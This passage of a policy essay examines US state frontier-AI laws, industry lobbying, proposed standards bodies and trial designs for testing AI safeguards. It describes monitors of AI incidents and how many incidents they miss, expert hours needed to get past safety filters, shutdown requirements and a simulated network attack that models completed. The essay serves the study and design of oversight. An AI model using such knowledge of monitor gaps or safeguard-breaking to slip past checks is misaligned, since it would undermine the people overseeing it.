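CSIS concludes that the states are "serving as laboratories of democracy". In its account, the most demanding approaches failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers, auditors and companies that rent out computing power, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 require much less.

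As a claim about whole bills, this rests on four decided cases, three passes and one veto. If one of the four had been certain to fail for reasons unrelated to strictness, there would have been a 25% chance that it was the strictest. Utah's HB 286 weakens the pattern further. It had duties close to SB 53's, plus a child-protection plan for popular chatbots, and it also failed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". With two failures among five bills, there would be a 40% chance that the strictest was one of them even if failure were unrelated to strictness.

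The evidence from individual provisions is stronger, because legislators left out the more demanding option in three cases. They removed requirements for outside evaluation from both SB 53 and RAISE, and they removed from RAISE a ban on releasing models that pose too much risk. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revived the shutdown requirement.

None of these provisions had been law anywhere in the United States, so no legislature could have dropped a demanding one because of poor results in another state. New York's choice of which models to cover is a good test of whether lawmakers were learning. An early version of RAISE covered "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained on the output of a larger one. This was probably a response to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The final version dropped distilled models and adopted California's computing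 and revenue limits. CSIS suggests that New York's legislators realised the rule would miss small, dangerous models made in other ways. But dropping the provision meant the rule missed distilled models too, so wanting to match California seems a better explanation. CSIS itself thinks that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect" on the bills that followed it.

Lobbying explains the omissions better. CSIS reports fierce opposition to outside evaluation in New York and thinks industry resistance was probably one reason rules against releasing risky models disappeared. In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve companies had written conditions for halting deployment into their own frameworks, so a legislature that copied what was common would have kept such a rule. Companies seem to accept a rule more readily when they can change it themselves.

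Companies also supply lawmakers with drafts. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill that borrows language from California's laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic had earlier offered states a model law, so some ideas may have passed from the company to the states and back. If so, a federal law would appear to draw on state experience when part of it began as an industry proposal.

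But industry does not always win. Illinois kept its audits. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked him to veto it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a spending bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

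All the rules share certain duties because those duties were easy to agree on. A company that already publishes a framework has to do little more to comply with a law that requires one, and a legislator can vote for that law without facing much opposition. Many of the same experts, companies and campaign groups also worked on several of the texts. Bengio supported SB 1047 before he worked on the EU's Code, and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped write both the Code and the report that Newsom commissioned. Utah's failure fits this explanation if we count the White House among the parties that have to agree.

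The best explanation for the laws' contents is that lawmakers included what was easy to agree on and left out what industry opposed. Legislators learned from earlier bills, but mostly about which provisions could pass, as Gilardi suspects governments do in general. The laboratory metaphor is also misleading here because a bill that never becomes law has no measurable effect on risk. The laws that do pass apply largely to the same few companies at once, so if OpenAI's safety record improves in 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether California's law or New York's caused the improvement.

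California's politicians changed their minds after the break-ins of 2026. In June, CSIS wrote that the shutdown idea had lost traction. But on 18 November Newsom, who had vetoed the bill that first contained a shutdown requirement, released recommendations from a panel of four experts that would let the state order an emergency shutdown, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports. The incidents were not his only reason, since many people expect him to run for president and he presented the plan as a contrast with Donald Trump's approach. If California learned something, it was from accidents that several companies shared, not from comparing their frameworks.

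### Can SB 53 produce the evidence that lawmakers lacked?

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue in a November 2026 Carnegie report that the purpose of SB 53 is to generate evidence for later policy. On this view, it doesn't count against the law that California acted before it knew which rules worked.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53's approach "trust but verify" and trace the idea to the report that Newsom commissioned. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, so California trusts them to design their own protections and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims about risks and how well the protections work. California still has to make decisions that will affect how useful the evidence is, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues hope the results will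 inform federal policy and write that SB 53 should not be the last word.

This is a good reason to prefer SB 53 to no law, and it explains why a legislature might deliberately leave companies free to differ. One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to the California office that receives incident reports. Their knowledge of both sides is useful, but readers may reasonably want someone less involved to judge whether the law is working.

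So far, the scheme's provisions for trusting companies are far better developed than its provisions for checking them. SB 53 makes outside evaluation optional, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Without independent checks, the state would mostly collect companies' own accounts of their safeguards, which would help show what is feasible but would be much weaker evidence of which safeguards reduce risk.

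Lawmakers may also act before the evidence is in. California's first annual summary of incident reports is due in 2027, yet Newsom's panel has already proposed replacing the companies' discretion with state standards. The best-documented incidents of 2026 became public through a victim, the companies' announcements and the press, so the proposals that followed were a response to evidence that SB 53 did not produce.

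### Will the differences last?

Several plans now under way would make the companies more alike. Running the same tests and counting incidents the same way would make it easier for regulators to compare the companies' different rules, but adopting the same thresholds and safeguards would leave regulators with no differences to learn from.

| Plan | Status in early December 2026 | What it would make more uniform |
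|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies signed in September; voluntary | Internal monitoring, outside audits, board review |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | Tests before release, incident reports, certification of auditors |
| California's SB 813 | Signed; the state is preparing to carry it out | The system for approving independent verifiers |
| Newsom's panel | Recommendations only | Minimum safety standards, incident reports within 48 hours |
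| FRONTIER Act in Congress | Not passed; its sponsor is revising it | Transparency, audits and incident reporting across states |

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits its signatories to four layers of control. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists them as controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, outside auditors, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits and enforces repairs. The accord would thus make oversight more similar across the companies, some of which had outside review while others relied on internal committees. It sets no capability thresholds, according to law firms' published summaries, and it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the text is one page long.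 The accord could still acquire some legal weight, because voluntary commitments can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argues.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed the work in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to a report in The Information cited in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for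 Frontier AI* (2026). They then hoped to launch without the government by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By 3 December there was no sign of a launch, and the body's enforcement powers remained unclear.

Common tests from such a body could help regulators a great deal. But the three companies would be setting standards for their competitors, and Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere had the thinnest framework in METR's comparison, so it would probably have to change the most, which gives Gomez a motive to object. He may still be right that a small company would face costs that its larger rivals could easily absorb.

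California's SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess the safety of AI systems. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of auditors and standards for their independence. Governor Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on both, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Verifiers who applied one method to several developers would supply the consistent measurements that regulators lack. If each company can choose its verifier, though, companies that expect bad results may look for a lenient one. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Newsom's panel proposes licensing the verifiers and suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to them.

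The panel also wants the state, not the companies, to set baseline standards. This would be the biggest change for the policy-laboratory claim, because companies could then differ only above the state's minimum. Regulators could no longer compare companies that meet the minimum with companies that do not, though better protection would probably justify that loss. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

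Federal law could override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan, a Democrat, published an outline of changes that would let stricter state laws survive. Obernolte, a Republican, has not signed on to them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but Democrats will control both chambers from January. President Trump's administration has also tried to override state laws without Congress, through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

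Either version of the bill would mainly affect differences between states. Its effect on differences between companies depends on whether Congress also sets thresholds and safeguards. A federal law modelled on SB 53 would leave companies as free to differ as they are now, even if it overrode every state law. A comprehensive federal law is probably some way off. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate, speaking at a panel on 1 December, both doubted that Congress would pass one within a year.

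Technical standards may reduce the differences between companies sooner. An American standards committee began work in June on a common framework for managing frontier AI risks, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, have signed a declaration committing them to common technical standards. Google and Meta have not signed the declaration.

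New differences still appear. On 30 November Anthropic announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on more capable successors. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes the wait as experimental. On the same day OpenAI called for common industry standards, so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to faster competitors. If other developers soon agree to the same wait, regulators will have little time to compare Anthropic with companies that do not wait.

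## What evidence would count, and how could it be produced?

Regulators in other fields have sometimes tested whether a rule works by randomly choosing who had to follow it. Two such studies are useful models for AI because they evaluated outside audits and government inspections, and lawmakers now want similar checks on AI developers.

### Two trials that measured results

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for 233 randomly chosen plants out of 473 (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For two years, these plants were randomly assigned auditors, who received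 a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 plants kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates (dust and soot), when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Plants under the new system then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

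The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A regulator who adopted only random assignment might see a much smaller effect.

California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspection sites by lottery, which let researchers study the effect of inspections years later. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales or put firms out of business.

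Their choice of data was as important as the lottery. An inspection can prompt an employer to keep better injury records, which would make inspected workplaces look more dangerous. Levine and colleagues therefore counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, which depend less on the employer's record-keeping. AI regulators face the same problem with incident reports, because oversight can prompt a developer to record more incidents.

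Both studies also measured a frequent outcome at hundreds of sites. If injuries occur independently, an evaluator needs about 1,700 injuries in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9.4% fall. Nobody could run such a study on AI catastrophes, but evaluators could run one on proxies such as blocked test requests, which a company can generate by the thousand in a day. The number of developers is harder to increase, so a good design for AI has to compare units smaller than companies, such as models, audits or streams of requests.

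| Design | What it would show | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared measurement of thresholds | Whether two companies would treat the same model as dangerous | Test runs and access to unreleased models | Estimates of harm depend on guesses |
| The same safeguards on several models | Whether protection comes from the filter or the model | Expert time, and rivals sharing their filters | It covers only the first step of an attack |
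| Safeguards introduced at staggered dates | What changes when a company adds a safeguard | Some companies go without it for longer | There are few companies, and misusers can switch between them |
| Randomly assigned auditors | Whether auditors report more honestly when companies do not choose them | A common fund, and repeat checks | Honest audits may not reduce risk |
| Incident reports with denominators | How often failures happen for a given amount of use | Logging, and legal exposure for companies | Careful companies find more incidents |
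| Success criteria published in advance | Whether a measure did what the company expected | Very little | Companies can choose easy targets |

### One yardstick for dangerous abilities

The July 2026 paper by Anterola and colleagues is the most developed proposal for shared measurement. They want a common minimum threshold and a common procedure for testing it, with each company free to set stricter thresholds of its own. For misuse, they translate every company's wording into expected harm. They divide the danger into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware, and estimate each one separately:

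added harm = s × (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. Subscript 1 means with the model and subscript 0 means without it. The factor s depends on how the company releases the model. It is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers, less than 1 if only vetted customers can, and possibly more than 1 if the company publishes the weights.

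For example, suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed and each success costs $200,000, for a total of $20 million. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the total rises to $60 million, so public release adds $40 million a year. If admitting only vetted customers cuts exposure to a tenth, the added harm is $4 million. But if the success rate with the model is really 4%, public release adds $100 million. If an evaluator could be wrong by a factor of three about each of N, P and h, their estimate of the total with the model could be 27 times too high or too low.

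The paper's own estimate has this weakness. It puts the added harm from public access to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview at about $68 billion a year. The calculation starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, a figure that could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That range alone would put the added harm between about $14 billion and $136 billion. Anterola and colleagues chose the remaining values themselves, including the effect of vetting customers, and describe them as illustrative. They also assume that AI gives defenders no help. They rely only on the conclusion that holds despite these uncertainties, which is that fully public access would add more than $1 billion in expected harm a year. That figure is not directly comparable with the $1 billion threshold in Senate Bill 53, because the law counts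 damage from a single incident.

A regulator could adopt their proposed cyber test without accepting any of these dollar figures. The test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model crosses the lowest threshold if it completes the whole attack at least some of the time, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). The budget has to be fixed because models succeed more often when they can work for longer. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack, but two released in April 2026 did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten when AISI reported on it that month, and in six of ten in a later evaluation.

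OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and applied the safeguards its framework requires for that rating. Anthropic's model did better on the test, but no rule in Anthropic's framework applied. Under a common threshold, both models would have required stronger safeguards in the same month, and an outsider could have compared how the two companies responded to the same result.

The proposed rule needs to change before anyone adopts it. Anterola and colleagues do not want a single lucky run to decide the outcome, so they count the threshold as crossed only if the lower end of a statistical confidence interval is above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would cross the threshold in 40% of ten-run tests and 92% of fifty-run tests, so a company that preferred to avoid the threshold would want as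 few runs as possible. The regulator would have to set the number of runs, as the paper recommends, and should also require more than one success.

The paper also lists models that failed all ten runs as succeeding less than 5% of the time. That is too confident, because ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

Shared tests also become less useful as models improve. The paper excludes one popular hacking benchmark because models already score about 93% on it. The lowest threshold in the simulated attack is probably close to being too easy for the leading companies' models, since GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's harder network on every completed run. Anterola and colleagues propose higher thresholds for discovering unknown flaws and for attacking well-defended targets. Regulators would need to keep adding higher thresholds and keep some tests secret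 so that companies cannot train on them.

### Why the method stalls in biology

The companies' thresholds for known biological weapons look similar, but Anterola and colleagues could not turn them into a measured minimum. They describe an attack as a chain of six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. If every stage is necessary, the chance that the attack succeeds is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded. Language models mostly help with stages that depend on information. Other stages depend on materials and practical skill, and researchers have no agreed way to test how much AI helps with some of the most consequential of these.

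Suppose a model triples a novice's chance of planning an attack correctly, from 20% to 60%. If the chance of completing all the later stages is one in 10,000, the overall chance of success rises from one in 50,000 to about one in 17,000. If the chance of completing the later stages is one in 100, the overall chance rises from one in 500 to about one in 167. A knowledge test would give the same result in both cases, though the overall chance is a hundred times higher in the second. Anterola and colleagues don't assign numbers to the frequency of attempts or the harm from each, so their formula cannot yet produce an estimate for biology.

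They also doubt that agreement on wording is worth much. Two companies could adopt identical thresholds and still disagree about whether a model passes them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model passed the threshold for known weapons. It added that many models already passed its threshold for new weapons if the wording was read literally, but it did not think the literal reading captured the intended risk.

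### Trying the same safeguards on different models

FAR.AI's cost estimates for breaking each company's safeguards apply to whole products, so they do not show whether the protection comes from the model's training or from the filters around it. A regulator could measure the two effects separately by putting each company's filters on several companies' models. The hypothetical results below give the hours an expert needs to get past the safeguards.

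| | Company A's filter | Company B's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's model | 10 | 3 |
| Company B's model | 8 | 2 |

As sold, A's product takes 10 hours to break and B's takes 2. Averaged over the two models, A's filter adds 6.5 hours compared with B's. Averaged over the two filters, A's model adds 1.5 hours compared with B's. The regulator would learn that a rule about filters would do more here to make products harder to break than a rule about training. Testing only the two products on sale couldn't show this, because they differ in both filter and model.

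Testing four filters on four models makes 16 combinations. If three experts each spent up to ten hours on each combination, the test would take at most 480 hours, or 12 weeks of one person's work. That is little work, but companies would have to let a neutral laboratory run their filters on competitors' models. Filters tuned to one company's model might also do badly on another's, which would make them look weaker than they are. Testers could reduce this problem by allowing a short time to adjust the filters.

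### Staggering the start dates

If several companies have agreed to add a safeguard, a regulator can randomly choose the order in which they add it. Every company ends up with the safeguard, and in the meantime the companies still waiting show what would have happened without it. To estimate the safeguard's effect, the evaluator subtracts the change in outcomes at the waiting companies from the change at those that have started.

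For example, a regulator sends 1,000 planted dangerous requests to each company before and after the first group switches on a new filter. In the first group, the number that get through per thousand falls from 100 to 40. In the group still waiting, it falls from 90 to 80, perhaps because every company was also improving its models. The filter's effect is therefore a reduction of 60 − 10 = 50 per thousand. Comparing only the first group's results before and after would have overestimated the reduction at 60.

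Planted requests are better evidence than real misuse because they stay where the regulator sends them, while real misusers may move to companies still waiting to add the filter. They also allow a finer comparison within one company, which could switch the filter on for a random half of its test accounts and compare the halves on the same day. This test has a large sample and holds the staff, budget and model constant, but it does not show whether the filter would work as well at other companies.

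If companies introduce a safeguard at different times, some people go without protection for longer. This is easiest to justify when companies could not all start at once anyway, for example because too few people are qualified to install and check the safeguard. It would be hard to justify delaying a filter that everyone already agrees is necessary.

### Auditors whom the companies do not choose

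California's planned system of independent verifiers could be used to run an AI version of the Gujarat trial. Companies would pay into a common fund, the state would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat part of each audit. To learn whether this makes audits more accurate, the state would have to leave some audits under the old arrangement.

Randomising each audit would work better than randomising by company, which gives too few cases. If six developers took part and three were assigned auditors, there would be only 20 ways to pick the three. Even if those three had the most accurate audits, the result would have a one in 20 chance of arising by luck. If each audit were randomised instead, ten companies with four audits a year each, on subjects such as weight security and misuse filters, would produce 80 cases in two years.

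Checking auditors' accuracy also requires knowing the right answer. Engineers in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions with a probe, but a second audit of an AI company's security would only provide another opinion. The state could instead arrange with a few people in each company to plant harmless flaws, such as an account with too much access, and count how many the auditors report. Eighty audits, 40 of each type, would be enough to detect an increase from 50% to 80% in the share of flaws reported, provided the audits were independent. In practice, audits of the same company would have similar results, so the experiment would need more audits and take somewhat longer.

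The trial would show whether auditors report what they find, which they must do for audits to be reliable. It would not by itself show whether companies then become safer. The Gujarat team could tell whether audits reduced pollution only because they went back and measured it. The state also has to find enough auditors who understand frontier AI and do not depend on the companies for future work.

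### Counting the incidents that nobody found

Incident reports would be far more useful if companies also reported how many runs could have had an incident and how reliably they detect incidents. Their logs already contain the number of runs.

Companies can estimate the second from two monitors that work independently. Suppose an automated monitor finds 40 incidents and a team of reviewers finds 30, of which 20 are the same. The reviewers caught half of the monitor's 40, so their 30 are probably about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 60. The two together found 50, so about 10 went unnoticed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method underestimates the total when both monitors tend to miss the same incidents, as two monitors built on similar AI models probably would. Companies can check the estimate by staging incidents and counting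 how many the monitors miss.

Collecting these numbers costs a company little compared with the lawsuits and headlines that might follow. A regulator could make reporting less risky by publishing rates alongside detection estimates and by punishing a company more heavily for an incident it hid than for one it reported.

### Saying in advance what would count as success

Medical researchers could once choose their measure of success after seeing the results, until funders and journals began to require them to register trials beforehand. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large trials funded by a US health institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit for their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, after registration had become the rule. Other things changed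 in those years, such as the quality of the comparison group's treatment, but the drop is large.

Anthropic came close to this with its goal of finding as many ways around its weapons filters as outsiders do. Such a goal is more useful if someone outside the company grades it and the company names the result that would make it abandon the measure. Companies might still choose targets they know they can reach. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking each company to estimate its probability of meeting each goal. Anthropic gave an informal estimate when it described its confidence as moderate. A company that claims moderate confidence and meets every goal for several years is probably setting easy ones.

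### Anthropic's fourteen-day wait

Anthropic's new waiting period is a good test of these ideas, because the company describes it as an experiment and other developers have not adopted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a federal law with five elements, including a speed limit that would prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. He presents Anthropic's recent measures as "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework" and hopes to formalise them over time.

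According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the 14-day wait is one of those measures, and Amodei may lengthen it. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, during which a much more capable model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models".

The wait would probably delay progress by less than 14 days per model, because researchers can keep using the previous one. Suppose the old model makes them 1.6 times as fast as they would be without AI, and the new one makes them twice as fast. During the wait they do 14 × 1.6 = 22.4 days' worth of unassisted work instead of 28. Making up the missing 5.6 days' worth at the new speed takes 2.8 days. Release dates vary by weeks for many reasons, so nobody could detect a delay this small from them.

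Small delays can add up over several generations of models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports predictions from a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. His figures are the middle of wide ranges, and the model for the longer wait generously assumes that it would apply to every small improvement. A real trial could check these forecasts.

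The results of a trial would currently be hard to interpret because Anthropic has made several changes. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, moved staff to security work and paused the general release of some models. Amodei says the postponement helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. If Anthropic's models turn out safer in 2027, the postponement will be only one of several possible reasons.

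Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic's account of its schedule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the wait. The first complaint is a little too strong, since Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing that it had delayed a training run by more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. The second is more serious for the experiment, because some work, such as making a model follow instructions, may make it both safer and more useful for research.

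For other companies and regulators to learn from the wait, Anthropic would have to publish at least the following:

- The test for whether a new model "advances the frontier", and the dates on which each wait began and ended.
- The amount of research that used the new model during the wait, divided into exempt and forbidden work, with an outside check on a random sample of the decisions.
- The purpose of the wait. If it is to slow progress, Anthropic should measure research speed, and if it is to allow time for testing, it should count the problems that testers found.
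- The date on which staff discovered each serious problem with the model, including those they discovered after the wait.
- The cost, in computing power and staff time, and any exceptions the company made.
- The results that would lead the company to lengthen, shorten or drop the wait, announced before the first one begins.

The discovery dates would be especially useful to lawmakers choosing between a 14-day and a 90-day wait. Suppose staff find 20 serious problems in a model's first 90 days, 8 of them by day 14 and 17 by day 60. A 14-day wait would miss 60% of the problems and a 60-day wait would miss 15%. Companies without a waiting period could publish the same dates, so a regulator would not need to wait for another company to adopt one like Anthropic's.

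WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI assistance was much of the reason. That estimate provides a baseline for research speed, and METR could repeat the measurement after several waits. But if the speed keeps rising anyway, a simple comparison over time would make the wait look useless, so Anthropic would do better to vary its length at random, for example between 14 and 28 days for each model. With only a few frontier models a year, this would take several years to give a clear answer about speed, though each model would add to the record of discovery dates.

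Evaluators working inside the company could verify much of this. Anthropic says it has begun working with such evaluators and that it wants a law to give them roughly the same access as employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the access companies have granted so far falls short of that, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Checking dates and a sample of usage logs would require much less access than checking everything.

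### Should rules wait for evidence?

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, commissioned by Governor Newsom and led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, argues for laws that generate evidence. It says lawmakers should not wait for a disaster, and it accepts tests, simulations and the history of other industries as evidence. Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode, it notes, to predict that it would cause great harm. The report also argues that the evidence available later depends on the rules chosen now. Tobacco companies, for instance, knew more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public, and a duty to disclose would have brought that knowledge out sooner. The report therefore favours disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting as early steps.

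In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that industries can call for more evidence in order to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies did in the 1980s. They also argue that the available evidence is biased, because it favours risks that are familiar and easy to measure, and because AI companies control much of the research and access that would reveal other risks. A high standard of proof would therefore lead governments to neglect new risks even if everyone acted in good faith.

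The two positions are closer than they sound. Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals that would help governments identify and study risks, and say these should come first. Incident reports and outside audits fit both lists. The two sides disagree more over rules that require a specific safeguard, because lawmakers then have to decide how sure to be before imposing a cost.

How much evidence a regulator needs depends on what is at stake. Suppose a safeguard would cost the industry $50 million a year and, if it works, would prevent an expected $500 million of harm a year. Requiring it at once is worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that it works. A regulator who insisted on being 90% sure would do nothing in most of the cases where acting made sense. The regulator should require stronger evidence if the rule would be hard to repeal or might cause harm itself, for example by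 driving users to less careful developers. Listokin's argument about reversible policies supports this distinction, and a safeguard that companies can switch off is easier to reverse than a new agency or licensing system.

Casper and colleagues are right that regulators should not wait for these trials before acting, since a staggered introduction or an audit trial could take two years or more. But the objection does not apply to the faster designs. Companies could publish success criteria next month, and an evaluator could run a common test on their models within weeks, while lawmakers debate other measures.

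### A common floor or room to differ?

A common minimum standard makes the least safe companies safer, but it leaves regulators with no companies below the standard to compare with those above it. How much information this loses depends on what people could still have learned from the comparison.

Regulators would lose almost no evidence by setting a minimum standard for some protections. They don't need a company to keep safeguards as easy to break as Grok's for another year to learn that those safeguards are weak. After accidents at several companies, they also don't need more evidence that test environments should be isolated from the internet. A minimum standard that includes a shared method of measurement would also help regulators learn, because companies that exceed the minimum would be easier to compare.

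The case for letting companies differ is stronger where nobody knows the right answer, such as how long a waiting period should be, how to design internal monitoring, and whether a cyber threshold should refer to a model's abilities or to the harm it would add. A uniform rule on any of these would write a guess into law, and if every company followed it, none could show that another approach worked better. Such a rule might still be worth making if the danger is serious enough.

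Regulators could use one law to set a minimum and vary what they require above it. For example, they could make every company wait at least 14 days and choose at random which models must wait 60. The two trials worked in much this way. The comparison plants in Gujarat kept their ordinary audits, and the uninspected workplaces in California still had to obey the safety laws, so neither study took away a protection that people already had.

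No existing law sets such a floor. Anterola and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for falling below a shared standard. They look to the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to the bill for that standard. They also want someone to have the power to demand data on how often people get past identity checks, break safeguards or take over other users' accounts, because without that data nobody can tell whether limiting access reduces harm.

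Biology is the hardest case, because the danger is among the greatest and there are no data on which to base a measured minimum standard. A legislature could still require specific protections, such as filters on all traffic that reaches a capable model, including contractors' chats, without first agreeing on an estimate of expected harm. It could also pay for the missing measurements. Anthropic found that new models arrived before long laboratory trials had finished, but that mainly affects the half of a trial in which novices use AI. The rate at which novices succeed at each practical step without AI will change much more slowly, and every company could use that measurement.
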